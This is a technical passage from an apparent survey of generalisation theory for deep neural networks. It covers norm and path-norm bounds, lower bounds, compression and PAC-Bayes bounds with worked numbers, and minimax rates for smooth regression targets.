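A growing margin can offset part of the growth in the product of spectral norms. If each of L layers has spectral norm 3 but lengthens the data by a factor of 2, the margins may grow like 2^L. The ratio of product to margin then grows like 1.5^L, which is about 5 at four layers and 58 at ten. The ratio would stay constant only if each layer stretched the data by its full spectral norm, which requires each layer's outputs to point in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

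The other factors matter as well. The table compares the factor multiplying B/(γ√n) in each bound, omitting constants and logarithms, for a network of L orthogonal layers of width h. The product of spectral norms for this network is exactly 1, and the reference matrix is zero.

| Bound | Factor | Orthogonal layers | h = 100, L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues | 2^L × Frobenius product | 2^L h^(L/2) | 160,000 |
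| Golowich and colleagues | √L × Frobenius product | √L h^(L/2) | 20,000 |
| Sellke | √(sum of R(k)) × Frobenius product | about h^(L/2) | about 10,000 |
| Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky | R | L^(3/2) h | 800 |
| PAC-Bayes version (2018) | spectral product × width and norm ratios | L^(3/2) h | 800 |

Such a network has W = Lh² = 40,000 weights, and parameter counting gives a gap of order √(WL/n), which here is 400/√n. The margin cannot help much, because this network's outputs are no larger in norm than its inputs, so B/γ is at least about 0.7. For these weights the norm bounds do no better than counting parameters, but they improve on it when a few directions dominate each layer or when the weights stay close to the reference matrices.

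### Adding up the paths

Norm products can also differ between networks that compute the same function. Suppose a network with one input and two hidden ReLU units has incoming weights 2 and 1 and outgoing weights 3 and −4. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged. But the largest incoming weight times the sum of the absolute outgoing weights rises from 2 × 7 = 14 to 20 × 4.3 = 86.

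The path norm avoids this. It multiplies the absolute weights along each path from input to output and adds up the results. Here it is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, and the change leaves it at 10. Neyshabur and colleagues showed that the path norm equals the smallest product of this kind that rescaling the units can achieve.

*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) develops a theory of deep networks of unlimited width based on the path norm. For ReLU networks with path norm at most P, it recovers a Rademacher bound of order P·√( (L + ln d) / n ), where L is the number of layers, d the number of inputs and n the sample size. It also shows that if each first-layer unit has a weight vector of length at most 1 and a bias between −1 and 1, the path norm is at most (S/L)^(L/2), where S is the sum of the squared weights that weight decay penalises. If S averages 4 per layer, this limit is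 2^L, so even a modest sum of squares allows a path norm of about 1,000 at ten layers.

Depth adds little once the path norm is fixed. Nakhleh and Nowak prove that networks of any depth with one input variable and path norm at most 1 are contained in a fixed enlargement of the two-layer class. Deep networks can represent rapidly oscillating functions with few units, but they do so by multiplying scales from layer to layer, which raises the path norm.

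### Lower bounds

A better proof cannot remove the product of norms if the norms are all one knows about the network. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky prove that the Rademacher complexity of ReLU networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most r is at least proportional to r. Golowich and colleagues prove a lower bound of order

B · M_1 ⋯ M_L · √h / (γ√n)

when the M_i limit only the spectral norms, so spectral norms alone cannot give a width-free bound. With Frobenius limits the factor √h disappears, and the lower bound matches their √L upper bound except for the depth factor. Their construction uses worst-case inputs and, beyond one layer, an activation that acts on several units together. Lower bounds of this kind concern a whole class of networks. They leave open a smaller bound for a particular trained network, if it uses information beyond the norms.

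*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (Magen and Shamir, 2023) shows how much the activation matters. It studies functions f(Ax), where A has Frobenius norm at most M, inputs have length at most 1, and f is any fixed function that never increases distances. If A is a single row, about (M/ε)² examples reduce the generalisation gap to ε. If A is a matrix, the number of examples required still doesn't depend on its dimensions, but it is exponential in (M/ε)², up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The paper proves that this is nearly the best possible. With M = 5 and ε = 0.5, a single row requires about 100 examples, while a matrix requires a number whose logarithm is of order 100.

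This is because A stretches at most (M/ε)² directions by more than ε, so ignoring the others changes the output little. What remains is an arbitrary function f of about (M/ε)² variables, and the number of examples needed to cover all such functions is exponential in the number of variables. The bound extends to deep networks and uses only the Frobenius norm of the first layer and the product Λ of the spectral norms of the other layers. Its exponent contains Λ², which is 6,561 for Λ = 81. Peeling bounds avoid this exponential growth because a ReLU acts on each unit separately.

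Training usually starts from random weights A_0, so it would be useful to limit the distance ‖A − A_0‖_F instead of the norm of A. Magen and Shamir prove that no size-free bound of this kind exists for general f, even if the spectral norm of A_0 is below 3ε. In their construction, A_0 turns each of n inputs into a code for its index, and a change of Frobenius norm at most 1 adds a code for a complete list of n labels. The function f then looks up the right label, so the class can fit any labels on any number of points. For one hidden layer with a smooth activation applied to each unit separately, they prove a size-free bound with polynomial dependence on the norms. They leave open whether it also holds for ReLU, which is not smooth.

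The negative result concerns uniform convergence, and learning can succeed without it. For linear predictors with several outputs and a convex loss, Magen and Shamir construct a case in which some function in the class always has a misleading training error. Stochastic gradient descent still reaches an excess risk of ε with about (M/ε)² examples.

### When the norms grow

Golowich and colleagues call their bound size-independent because it contains neither width nor depth once the norms have fixed limits. They also note that a fixed limit on the product of the norms is quite restrictive in practice, since a Frobenius norm of 2 in each of L layers gives a product of 2^L. An orthogonal layer of width h has Frobenius norm √h, so widening the network raises the norm and therefore the bound. Scaling each layer down to Frobenius norm 1 does not help, because the signal then shrinks by a factor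 of √h per layer. With h = 100 and four layers, the outputs and margins would be 10,000 times smaller.

The target function can also require large norms. In *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025) study how well networks can approximate functions with r bounded derivatives of d inputs when a product of the layer norms is at most K. If d exceeds 2r, the worst-case error over these functions is at least of order (K²L)^(−r/(d−2r)) at depth L, whatever the width. With d = 10 and r = 1, halving this lower bound at fixed depth requires a K sixteen times as large. The Rademacher bound is proportional to K/√n, so keeping it at the same level then takes 256 times as many examples.

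A bound proportional to K/√n falls like 1/√n only if K stays constant as n grows. If K grows like n^a, the bound scales like n^(a − 1/2), so it does not fall when a is one half or more. Measurements of trained networks, discussed later, find norms that grow with n.

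## What is gained when the network is sparse or can be compressed?

A network with millions of weights can still be simple if most of them are zero, or if a short file is enough to reproduce its predictions. The Occam bound limits the generalisation gap using the length of a function's description, so a shorter description gives a smaller bound. It requires no limit on the norms of the weights, so it avoids the products of norms that make norm bounds so large for deep networks.

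### The price of a non-zero weight

Suppose only s of a network's W weights are non-zero. A description has to give their positions and their values. There are at most (eW/s)^s ways to choose the positions, so stating them takes about s·log₂(eW/s) bits. If each value takes v bits, the Occam bound limits the gap to

√( (s ln(eW/s) + s v ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ),

apart from a negligible cost for stating s. The gap scales like √(s log W / n), so W enters only through a logarithm.

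Zhang and colleagues trained a network of 1,735,178 parameters on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, for which 32 bits per parameter gave a bound of 19.6. If pruning (setting small weights to zero) left 1% of the weights non-zero, and 4 bits were enough for each value, the positions of these weights would take about 140,000 bits and their values about 70,000. The total of 210,000 bits would give a bound of 1.21, which is sixteen times smaller but still vacuous. Doubling W while keeping the same number of non-zero weights would add only one bit for each of them and raise the bound to 1.25.

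For a bound of 0.5, the network must be described in about 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kB. At 4 bits per value, this allows about 2,400 non-zero weights, or one in 720. The pruned network must still fit the training data, because its training error adds to the bound. The number of non-zero weights also determines how fast sparse networks learn smooth functions, as discussed in the next section.

Researchers also call a network sparse when each neuron has few inputs or when few neurons are active on any one example, and they sometimes call low-rank weight matrices "rank-sparse". A network can have any of these properties without any zero weights, and each property leads to a different bound.

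### Few inputs per neuron

In a convolutional network, each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the layer below. Norm bounds become very loose when applied to such a layer as one large matrix. If a layer applies the same filter at 100 positions, its matrix has ten times the Frobenius norm of the filter, and peeling bounds multiply these factors over the layers.

Galanti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks*, peel the network neuron by neuron instead. Let ρ be the product, over the layers, of the largest filter norm in each layer, and let k be the largest number of inputs that any neuron reads. For layers in which all neurons read equally many inputs, their bound is

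Rad ≤ (ρ/n) · (1 + √(2L ln(2k))) · √(P·S).

Here P is the product, over the layers, of the number of inputs per neuron, and S is the largest total that any pixel reaches when its squared values are summed over the n examples. For a binary tree over 2^L pixels, P equals the number of pixels. When all pixels have similar magnitudes, P·S is roughly the sum of the squared lengths of the n inputs, and the bound is of order ρB√L/√n for inputs of length B. The bound of Golowich and colleagues is larger for this tree by a factor of 2^(L(L−1)/4), which is 32 at five layers and about six million at ten.

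The bound uses only the largest filter norm in each layer, so it is the same whether or not the neurons share weights. Galanti and colleagues take this as a sign that sparse connections, not weight sharing, are the critical component in the success of convolutional networks. This is only suggestive, since weight sharing could still reduce the true gap without changing the upper bound.

They also trained a five-layer convolutional network with 246,886 parameters to distinguish two classes of synthetic CIFAR-like images. They fixed the filter norms in every layer except the last, where they applied weight decay. Under this training, ρ did not keep growing with n, and ρ/√n fell below 1 once n exceeded 10,000. The full bound multiplies this ratio by a depth factor of more than 6 and by the size of the inputs, so a ratio just below 1 is not enough to make the bound non-vacuous.

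### Few active neurons per example

On any given example, some ReLU units output zero, so only part of the network affects the result. If 30 of the 500 units in a layer are active, the weights of the other 470 have no effect on the output for that example. However, the active units differ from one example to the next, so we cannot just delete the inactive ones and count the remaining weights.

Muthukumar and Sulam (2023), in *Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks*, measure how far below zero the sums of the inactive units lie, relative to the norms of the weights and inputs. If they lie far enough below, a small random change to the weights leaves these units off. The resulting change in the output then depends only on the small matrix that connects the active units. Feeding this into a PAC-Bayes argument gives a bound for the trained network itself, without added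 noise:

true error ≤ (share of training examples with too small a margin) + 2(L−1) · (share of training examples on which too few units are safely inactive) + a term of order √(KL/n).

The KL divergence here is the sum, over the layers, of the squared distance between the trained weights and the prior's weights, divided by twice the variance of the noise that the layer tolerates. In the PAC-Bayes bound of 2018, this variance is inversely proportional to the width. Here it is inversely proportional to the product of the number of units not counted as inactive and the logarithm of the width. The product of norms affects only the first two terms, not the KL divergence, because it sets both the margin and the distance below zero that an example must reach. Counting more units as inactive reduces the KL term but makes more training examples fail the second condition, so the best number to count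 depends on the trained network.

Muthukumar and Sulam computed the bound for networks with one hidden layer of 100 to 1,000 units, trained on up to 55,000 MNIST images. At width 100 (79,400 weights), the bound was non-vacuous when they centred the prior on a network trained on 5% of the data, but close to 100% when they centred it at zero. The bound did not rise sharply with width. Muthukumar and Sulam think this is probably because the wider networks had a smaller share of stably active units.

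### Low-rank weight matrices

An h × h matrix of rank r is the product of an h × r matrix and an r × h matrix, so about 2hr numbers describe it instead of h². *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) shows that a network with L such layers needs on the order of hrL² examples, up to logarithmic factors. Counting all the weights gives h²L², which is about 50 times as many for a width of 512 and a rank of 10.

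Trained matrices are rarely of exactly low rank, but many of their singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions) may be small. Ledent and colleagues therefore replace the rank with the sum of the p-th powers of the singular values, with p between 0 and 2. This sum approaches the rank as p goes to 0 and equals the squared Frobenius norm at p = 2. In their proof, they split the singular values at a threshold τ. The sum limits how many singular values can exceed τ, and they count the parameters needed to describe this part of the matrix. The remaining singular values form a matrix of small norm, to which they apply a norm-based covering argument, and the best τ balances the two parts.

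The bound holds for all p at once, so one can choose p for each layer after training. If all layers use the same p, the product of spectral norms is raised to the power p/(p+2). For ten layers of spectral norm 3 and p = 0.5, this reduces a factor of about 59,000 to 9. The power of the width also increases with p.

Deep networks trained with weight decay may have low rank without any explicit constraint. For a linear network with L layers and no ReLUs, the smallest sum of squared weights that produces an overall matrix A is L times the sum of the singular values of A raised to the power 2/L. With ten layers, a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 needs a sum of 20, while one with singular values 2 and 0 needs only 11.5, although its squared Frobenius norm is twice as large. Other work has found similar effects in networks with nonlinear activations under specific conditions. Ledent and colleagues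 add that smaller layers do not always have low rank, and that their bound remains vacuous for large networks unless it is optimised aggressively.

### Noise stability and compression

A large margin can also make a classifier compressible. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) first show this for a linear classifier with a weight vector of length 1, inputs of length 1 and margin γ. They keep each weight w_i with probability 8w_i²/γ², replace it by γ²/(8w_i) if kept, and set the others to zero. Each weight keeps its value on average, and only about 8/γ² weights are non-zero, however many the original classifier has. With γ = 0.1 that is 800 weights. With reasonable probability, the random error on a given input is smaller than the margin, so the sparse classifier gives the same prediction.

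Their general theorem has the same structure. Suppose a trained network f can be replaced by a network g with q parameters, each with at most u possible values, without changing any output on the training examples by more than γ. Then, with high probability,

true error of g ≤ share of training examples on which f has a margin below γ + O( √( q log u / n ) ).

The description of g may also refer to random numbers drawn before training, which add nothing to its length.

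For deep networks, the compression relies on a property that Arora and colleagues call noise stability. They injected Gaussian noise into a layer of VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The noise vector was 10% as long as the layer's input. The relative error fell rapidly as the signal passed through the higher layers, probably because training aligns the signal with the directions that each layer stretches most, while noise spreads over all directions.

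The "layer cushion" μ_i measures this alignment as the smallest ratio, over the training examples, of the length of a layer's output A_i z to ‖A_i‖_F · ‖z‖. It is 1/√h for an orthogonal matrix of width h, and 1 for a rank-one matrix if every input z is parallel to its right singular vector. An "interlayer cushion" μ_i→ measures the same thing for the part of the network above layer i.

The compression draws matrices of random signs before training. For each layer it stores only the inner products of the weight matrix with these random matrices, and rebuilds an approximate weight matrix from them. The error behaves like Gaussian noise, so it fades on the way to the output, and a layer with large cushions needs few stored numbers. The resulting gap is of order

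√( C²L² · max‖f(x)‖² · Σ 1/(μ_i² μ_i→²) / (γ² n) ),

up to logarithmic factors, where C measures how much the ReLUs shrink the signal. The largest output on the training data replaces the product of spectral norms, which is the largest output that the norms would allow.

For VGG-19, the best earlier norm-based measure was about 10^15, far above the parameter count, while the measure from Arora and colleagues was below it. The gain was uneven across layers: one layer with 2.36 million weights had an effective parameter count of about 22,700, but an earlier layer with 590,000 weights had one of about 3.5 million. The effective counts for the seven layers they report add up to about 4.2 million, even without constants, logarithms and the depth factor. This is far more than the 50,000 training images, so the bound is still vacuous.

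The bound does move in the right direction. AlexNet had larger cushions when trained on true labels than on random ones. For VGG-19, the bound and the test error both kept falling after the training error had reached almost zero, though the bound fell less.

### Non-vacuous bounds from compressed files

The Occam bound allows any compression method, including those that engineers developed to fit networks onto small devices. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) applied it to networks they had pruned (setting some weights to zero) and quantised (rounding the remaining weights to a small set of values). The compressed file lists the positions of the non-zero weights, the allowed values (the codebook), and which of these values each non-zero weight takes.

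Adding Gaussian noise to the non-zero weights can shorten the effective description further. If the noise barely affects the predictions, many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, so the description does not need to specify one exactly. The bound then applies to the noisy network. For LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with 431,000 parameters, keeping 1.5% of the weights at 4 bits each gave a file of 8.1 KiB, and the tolerance to noise reduced the effective size to 6.23 KiB.

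They also use a sharper formula than the square root. If p̂ is the training error and κ is the description length in bits times ln 2, divided by n, then up to small terms

true error ≤ the smallest value, over c > 0, of (1 − e^(−(c·p̂ + κ))) / (1 − e^(−c)).

On ImageNet, their MobileNet had an effective size of 350 KiB and made errors on 35% of the training images. The square-root formula would give an error bound of about 123%, which is uninformative, but the sharper one gives 96.5%.

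The sharper formula always gives a bound below 100% if the training error is below 100%, so the bound should be compared with the error rate of random guessing. The pruned CIFAR-10 network in the example above, with 210,000 bits, would have a bound of about 94.5% even with no training errors, which is worse than the 90% error from guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, guessing gives 99.9% error, so the 96.5% bound is a small improvement.

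Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made compressed networks much smaller by training in a random subspace. Training starts from random weights and can change them only along a limited number of random directions fixed beforehand. Lotfi and colleagues tune the number of directions to get the best bound. The learned part is then a short list of coordinates, which they quantise and encode. The initial weights and the directions do not depend on the data, so they add nothing to the compressed size.

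| Data | Source | Network | Effective size | Bound on the error | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Zhou and colleagues | LeNet-5 | 6.23 KiB | 46% | 90% |
| MNIST | Lotfi and colleagues | LeNet-5 | 0.38 KB | 11.55% | 90% |
| ImageNet | Zhou and colleagues | MobileNet | 350 KiB | 96.5% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Lotfi and colleagues | MobileViT | 46.3 KB | 94.1% | 99.9% |

Lotfi and colleagues also obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for FashionMNIST (small images of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a prior that does not depend on the data.

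The ImageNet file shrank by 87%, but the bound improved by only 2.4 percentage points. By the formula above, a bound of 94.1% at 46.3 KB implies that the compressed network misclassifies about three quarters of its training images, compared with about 4% for the MNIST network. Strong compression thus reduces accuracy, and the bound reflects both the smaller file and the higher training error. *Position* (2025), an audit of generalisation measures, objects that such a bound arguably measures the quality of the compression scheme more than it explains why the original network generalises.

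Zhou and colleagues estimated that if a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy on ImageNet could be compressed to 30 KiB, the formula would bound its error at about 32%, close to the true error of 30%. Lotfi and colleagues compressed a network to within a factor of two of this size, but it was much less accurate.

Overfitting limits how far a network can be compressed. Zhou and colleagues prove that if a network's training error is much lower than its true error, its predictions on an example give some information about whether that example was in the training set. The network must therefore store information about the sample, and its average description length grows in proportion to the sample size n. They also trained a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with different fractions of random labels. Removing half the weights barely reduced training accuracy in any version.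 Under heavier pruning, the versions with more random labels lost accuracy faster.

### Bounds for the unmodified network

These compression bounds apply to the compressed network, not to the one that training produced, as Arora and colleagues point out about their own theorem. Two networks can agree on every training example and disagree on all other inputs. A small, accurate network could match the training-set outputs of a network that memorised those examples and gets everything else wrong, and the small network's bound would not limit the memorising network's error. Any bound for the original network must therefore use some information about how it behaves on new inputs.

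One way to extend a bound from the compressed network to the original is to prove that the two stay close. Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021), in *Compression Implies Generalization*, extend the framework of Arora and colleagues to give bounds for the original network. Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Compression based bound for non-compressed network*, bound the complexity of the set of differences between original and compressed networks. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, note that the bound of Suzuki and colleagues depends on universal constants that nobody can compute, so it gives a rate but no numerical value for a particular network.

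Bazinet and colleagues use unlabelled data instead. Let f be the trained network and h a simpler surrogate with a good bound of its own. Wherever f is wrong and h is right, the two must disagree, so

true error of f ≤ true error of h + probability that f and h disagree.

Estimating the last term requires only new, unlabelled inputs. Bazinet and colleagues set aside part of the training data for this purpose and apply the exact binomial limit to the number of disagreements. The bound does not include the complexity of f, so f can have any architecture and be trained by any method.

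Bazinet and colleagues compressed their surrogates with SubLoRA, which Lotfi and colleagues introduced in 2024. It trains only low-rank changes to the weight matrices and confines these changes to a random subspace. Before applying SubLoRA, Bazinet and colleagues trained the surrogate's starting weights on 20% of the training data for MNIST and 50% for CIFAR-10. Only the later changes then had to be stored in the file, which took 30 to 40 bytes.

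They also tried sample compression, where the surrogate depends on only a few of the training examples. Listing those examples takes few bits, and the rest serve as a test set. The table gives their bounds (in percent, with a failure probability of 1%) for a small convolutional network on MNIST and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last two bounds apply to the target network without a surrogate.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
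|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on a random subset, tested on the rest | 1.79 | 17.36 |
| Compressed surrogate | 3.45 | 35.06 |
| Sample compression (Pick-To-Learn) | 3.90 | 57.13 |
| PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.83 | 28.13 |
| Partition-based bound | 86.55 | 90.58 |
| Norm-based bound | 3.1 × 10^8 | 3.8 × 10^21 |
| *Measured test error* | *0.50* | *5.84* |

The partition-based bound comes from Than and Phan (2025), who divide the input space into regions and bound the error of the trained network without modifying it. The bound is close to the error rate of random guessing on both data sets, and is nearly the same for the easy one as for the hard one.

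Held-out data account for much of the tightness of the surrogate bounds. The best surrogate's bound is an ordinary test-set bound, since the surrogate never saw the examples used to compute it. On CIFAR-10, the compressed changes improved the pre-trained network only marginally, if at all, so the data meant for training them served mainly as a test set. Using the labels of the 9,000 images set aside to measure disagreement would also give a much tighter bound. A network that misclassified 5.84% of these images would have a true error of at most about 6.5%, with the same failure probability. The method is therefore most useful where new inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive.

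Bazinet and colleagues also computed bounds for two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, fine-tuned to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They trained the surrogates to imitate the models' predictions, and the compressed changes took about 2 KB. On a loss that cannot exceed 0.18, the bound was 0.059 for DistilBERT, against a measured loss of 0.012, and 0.152 for GPT-2, against a measured loss of 0.010.

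The disagreement term can also be used to compare two networks that are both too large for a useful bound of their own. For 4-bit versions of these language models, Bazinet and colleagues guaranteed, in the best cases, a true error at most about 2 percentage points higher than the full-precision model's.

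## How fast does error fall with sample size when the target function is smooth?

The bounds in the previous sections limit the generalisation gap and assume nothing about the target function. Statisticians often ask how fast the excess risk can fall as n grows if the target is smooth. Deep networks can reach nearly the fastest possible rates, but the proofs mostly assume that the number of non-zero weights is well below n and that training comes close to the lowest possible loss.

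### Smoothness and the minimax rate

In nonparametric regression, each example consists of an input x with d entries between 0 and 1 and an output y = f₀(x) + noise. The noise is zero on average, and the statistician assumes no particular formula for f₀. Under squared loss the best predictor is f₀ itself, so the excess risk of a trained network f̂ is the average of (f̂(x) − f₀(x))² over new inputs.

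The Hölder index β measures how smooth f₀ is. Let q be the largest whole number below β. A function has smoothness β if its derivatives up to order q exist and are bounded, and those of order q differ by at most a constant times ‖x − z‖^(β−q) between any two points x and z. With β = 1 the function has a limited slope, and with β = 2 its slope changes at a limited rate. The square root on [0, 1] has only β = 1/2, because it is infinitely steep at zero.

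Charles Stone proved in 1982 that the minimax rate for such functions is

n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

The exponent can be derived by dividing the input space into M equal cubes and fitting a polynomial on each. The cubes have side M^(−1/d), so the best polynomials miss f₀ by about M^(−β/d), which adds about M^(−2β/d) to the excess risk. Estimating a fixed number of coefficients per cube from noisy data adds about M/n. The two terms are equal when M = n^(d/(2β+d)), and their sum is then of the order of Stone's rate. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case, because f₀ could have a bump of height about M^(−β/d) on any of these cubes, and the n/M examples in a cube are too few to reliably distinguish the bump from noise.

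With smoothness β = 2 and input dimension d = 10, the rate is n^(−2/7), so halving the excess risk takes 2^(7/2), or about 11, times as much data. With d = 100 it takes about 67 million times as much, an example of the curse of dimensionality. To learn from inputs with hundreds or thousands of entries, a method needs targets with more structure than smoothness alone.

### Targets composed of simpler functions

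Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, assumes that the target is a composition of several steps,

f₀ = g_q ∘ ⋯ ∘ g_1 ∘ g_0.

Each step turns one list of numbers into another. Every output of step i depends on at most t_i entries of the input list, and has smoothness β_i as a function of them. An additive model f₀(x) = f_1(x_1) + ⋯ + f_d(x_d) has this form. Step 0 applies d functions of one variable each, so t_0 = 1, and step 1 adds the results. The sum depends on d variables but is infinitely smooth, so it does not slow the rate.

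Later steps can magnify errors made in earlier ones. If a later function has smoothness 1/2, an error of ε in its input can become an error of order √ε in its output. Schmidt-Hieber therefore defines the effective smoothness β_i* as β_i times the product of min(β_l, 1) over all later steps l. The rate is that of the worst step:

φ_n = the largest value, over i, of n^(−2β_i*/(2β_i* + t_i)).

When a one-variable function of smoothness 2 feeds into a one-variable function of smoothness 1/2, the inner function has effective smoothness 1 and a rate of n^(−2/3). The outer function has the slower rate, so φ_n = n^(−1/2). For an additive model with components of smoothness 2, φ_n is n^(−4/5) for any d. Halving the excess risk then takes about 2.4 times as much data, compared with about 11 times for a general function of ten variables of the same smoothness.

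The theorem covers ReLU networks with at most s non-zero parameters, weights and biases between −1 and 1, and outputs bounded by a fixed constant. The depth L must be at least a constant times log n, the hidden layers must be at least of order nφ_n units wide, and s must be of order nφ_n log n. The network in this class with the lowest training loss then has an expected excess risk of at most a constant times φ_n L log² n, which is of order φ_n log³ n when L is of order log n. Schmidt-Hieber also proves that no method can achieve a faster rate than φ_n over these targets if no step depends on more variables than the shortest earlier list contains, so under this condition the networks are optimal up to logarithmic factors.

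Some classical methods cannot exploit a target function's compositional structure. Suppose f₀(x) = h(x_1 + ⋯ + x_d), where h has smoothness α of at most 1. The excess risk of networks then falls as n^(−2α/(2α+1)), up to logarithmic factors. Schmidt-Hieber shows that the worst-case excess risk of estimators based on wavelets (localised waves at many scales) cannot fall faster than n^(−2α/(2α+d)). With α = 1 and d = 10, halving the worst-case excess risk takes at least 64 times as much data with a wavelet estimator and about 2.8 times as much with a network.

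### Balancing approximation against complexity

Suh and Cheng (2024), in *A Survey on Statistical Theory of Deep Learning*, summarise the inequality behind most results of this kind:

excess risk ≤ (complexity of the function class) / n + (approximation error)².

The complexity term falls as 1/n rather than 1/√n because squared loss with bounded outputs satisfies the variance condition described earlier. Schmidt-Hieber's proof shows how both terms depend on s.

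ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions, and the approximation error of methods based on such functions usually doesn't improve with smoothness beyond β = 2. Deep ReLU networks avoid this limit because they can approximate multiplication. Composing layers produces zigzag functions on [0, 1] whose number of teeth doubles with each layer, and a weighted sum of these zigzags approximates x² with an error that shrinks by a factor of 4 per layer. Products then follow from xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2, so a network can compute a separate Taylor polynomial on each of M small cubes. About log n layers make the multiplication errors negligible, which is why the theorem needs that depth. The network has of order M log n non-zero weights and approximates a function of t variables with smoothness β to within about M^(−β/t).

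The complexity term comes from a covering number. For networks with at most s non-zero weights, Schmidt-Hieber proves that

ln N(δ) ≤ (s + 1) · ln( 2(L + 1)V² / δ ),

where V is the product of (width + 1) over all layers, including input and output. Rounding every weight to a grid of spacing δ/((L+1)V) changes the output by at most about δ. Each non-zero weight then has about 2(L+1)V/δ possible values and at most V possible positions, and multiplying these choices over s weights gives the bound.

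The complexity term depends on the width only through ln V. A network with s non-zero weights uses at most s units in any layer, and deleting the others leaves its function unchanged. We can therefore replace every width above s by s, so ln V is at most of order L log s for a fixed number of inputs. The complexity term is then of order sL log n / n, whatever the width.

This is why the total number of parameters W can exceed n while the number of non-zero weights s cannot. If every hidden layer has n units, W is of order n²L, but weights equal to zero add nothing to the bound. Each non-zero weight adds about L log n / n, so s has to stay well below n. Taking M of order nφ_n, which is n^(t/(2β*+t)) for the worst step, balances the two terms and gives the value of s in the theorem. With a million examples and β = 2, nφ_n is about 19,300 for a general function of ten variables and about 16 for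 an additive one. Upper limits on t_i and β_i are enough to choose depth and width, but the right s depends on the unknown smoothness.

The same inequality and Stone's lower bound together show that these networks are not much larger than necessary. If far fewer weights could approximate every function of smoothness β, the excess risk would fall faster than the minimax rate, which is impossible. Approximating all such functions to within ε therefore takes at least order ε^(−d/β) / (L log(1/ε)) non-zero weights.

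The theorem gives a rate but no useful numerical bound at realistic sample sizes. Schmidt-Hieber made no attempt to minimise the constants, and his limit on the number of non-zero weights contains the factor 141(t + β + 1)^(3+t), which is about 36,000 for t = 1 and β = 2, and about 4 × 10^16 for t = 10 and the same β. The logarithmic factor is also large. At n = 1,000,000, log³ n is about 2,600, so φ_n log³ n is about 0.04 for the additive model and 51 for the general function of ten variables, before multiplying by any constants.

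### Fully connected networks and exact rates

Schmidt-Hieber's theorem limits the number of non-zero weights without fixing which ones they are, so it is hard to turn into a training procedure. *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression estimates* (Kohler and Langer, 2019) shows that fully connected ReLU networks achieve similar rates without sparsity, including for composed targets. The networks have either depth of order log n and width that grows with n, or fixed width and depth that grows with n.

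Kohler and Langer prove that a fixed-width network with W weights can approximate a function of smoothness β to within W^(−2β/d), while earlier sparse constructions reached W^(−β/d). Higher complexity offsets this gain. At fixed width, the depth L is proportional to W, so the VC dimension, which is at most of order WL log W, grows roughly as W². Ignoring constants and logarithms, balancing approximation error against complexity for β = 2, d = 10 and a million examples gives a deep, narrow network with about 140 weights, compared with 19,300 for the sparse construction.

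Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, removes the remaining logarithms. For fully connected networks of width N and depth L with bounded weights, he proves that the worst-case approximation error is of order

(N²L² log N)^(−β/d).

This is the best possible, because describing every function of smoothness β to within ε takes on the order of ε^(−d/β) units of information, and these networks can store only on the order of N²L² log N. Earlier constructions divided the input space into small cubes, stored each cube's Taylor coefficients in the digits of the weights, and read them out by bit extraction. Storing each coefficient separately takes a number of digits that grows like log n, which caused the extra logarithms. Nagler's network instead stores the differences between neighbouring coefficients, which are so small for smooth functions that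 one digit is enough for each.

If N²L² log N is of order n^(d/(2β+d)), any network in the class whose training loss is close enough to the lowest has an expected excess risk of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)), with no logarithmic factor. This holds for every input distribution on the unit cube and every combination of width and depth that gives the required size. Since W is of order N²L, the condition sets the order of WL log N, which has the same form as the VC dimension. This product grows more slowly than n, so Nagler's networks are not overparameterised.

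### Other kinds of smoothness

Hölder smoothness describes a function by its roughest point. *Adaptivity of deep ReLU network for learning in Besov and mixed smooth Besov spaces* (Suzuki, 2018) studies Besov spaces, which also contain functions that are rough in some places and smooth in others. Deep ReLU networks reach the minimax rate in these spaces, up to logarithmic factors, and outperform every linear estimator. A linear estimator predicts with a weighted sum of the observed outputs, using weights that do not depend on those outputs. Kernel ridge regression is linear, for example, so it cannot use the outputs to find where the function is rough and increase its resolution there. If the target has mixed smoothness, a stronger condition on derivatives taken in several variables at once, the networks also avoid the curse of dimensionality.

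Ma and Yang (2026), in *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks*, consider a class that goes back to Andrew Barron's work in 1993. A function belongs to it if the integral of (1 + |ξ|)^β times the size of its Fourier transform at frequency ξ is finite, so that high frequencies contribute little. Ma and Yang prove that the minimax rate, up to logarithms, is

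n^(−(d+2β)/(2d+2β)),

and that sparse ReLU networks with about n^(d/(2d+2β)) non-zero weights and a depth of order log² n reach it. This rate is faster than n^(−1/2) in any dimension. The class, however, becomes more restrictive as d grows. The rate is exactly what Stone's formula gives for smoothness β + d/2, and functions with roughly that many derivatives do belong to the class. The curse disappears because the required smoothness rises with the dimension.

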